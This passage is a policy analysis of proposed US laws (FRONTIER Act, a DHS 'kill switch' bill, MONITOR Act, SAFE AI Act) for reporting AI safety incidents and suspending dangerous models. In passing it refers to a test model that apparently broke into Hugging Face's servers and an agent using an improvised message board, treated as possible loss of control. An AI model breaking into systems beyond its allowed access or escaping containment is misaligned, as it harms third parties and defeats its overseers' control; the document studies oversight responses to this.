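1. A developer that reasonably believes a "critical safety incident" has occurred reports it within 72 hours to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Such incidents include theft of weights and loss of control, even without any harm.
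2. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer also has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.
3. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one the developer uses only internally. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 and requires a written finding, with a fresh one for each renewal.
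4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

These powers would fill the largest gap in PPD-41 by letting someone other than the developer decide whether a dangerous model runs. Commerce would join the FBI, CISA and ODNI as a fourth agency with an essential role. Within the federal government, only Commerce could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would prevent three agencies from giving a company three different orders. But if Commerce hesitated, CISA could object but not impose a restriction itself.

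To issue an order, officials would have to find a material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They could hardly have shown such a risk when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The duty to report would have applied more easily, provided that training the research model took more than 10^26 computing operations, the bill's threshold for a frontier model. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, which is odd because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

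The July text does not define "loss of control". OpenAI might have decided in May that an agent on an improvised message board was just a problem with a test. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, because of the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models.

The reporting provisions also leave out the cyber agencies. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, but the Under Secretary would have no stated duty to forward them to CISA, the FBI or ODNI. Alabama's attorney general could receive a report that CISA never sees. The 24-hour warning goes to any "law enforcement agency with jurisdiction", which might be a city police department. A sentence requiring Commerce to share reports immediately with the lead agencies would fix both problems.

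It is unclear whether the new official could handle an overnight emergency. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions but gives it a long list of rules to write within 180 days. The advocacy group ARI complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). Employees could raise some warnings through the public channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but the Under Secretary would not have to read them.

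Other House members would give the emergency power to DHS. Their bipartisan bill, introduced on 23 July, would let DHS order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a response to the same break-in. DHS has CISA and long experience of emergencies, but Commerce seems the better choice because it has CAISI and knows the models, and the hardest question is usually whether a particular model is dangerous. However, Commerce also has to promote American business, and it would need a duty desk staffed around the clock.

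Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a Targeted News Service news release. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, Transformer reports. That would make Commerce much more clearly responsible for prevention than the revised FRONTIER, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Approval before release would not on its own have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was only testing the model. Monitors inside the company might have stopped it, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors one of the most promising ideas.

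The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much like the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Such an evaluator might have seen the message board in May and asked why the tests were still running. Liability would give OpenAI a financial reason to care about Hugging Face's servers, which PPD-41 does not provide.

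A Commerce regulator would still need a place in the joint response. PPD-41 gives the department a seat on the Cyber Response Group but not normally in a Cyber UCG, and Trump did not name anyone from Commerce to the Super Intelligence Force. If Commerce wanted to shut down a model that the FBI wanted to watch, the two agencies would have to take the dispute to the White House, much as the FBI and CISA do now. An order to a developer also could not stop a stolen copy running abroad.

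Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the agencies would have to handle any incident before mid-2028 largely with their current arrangements.
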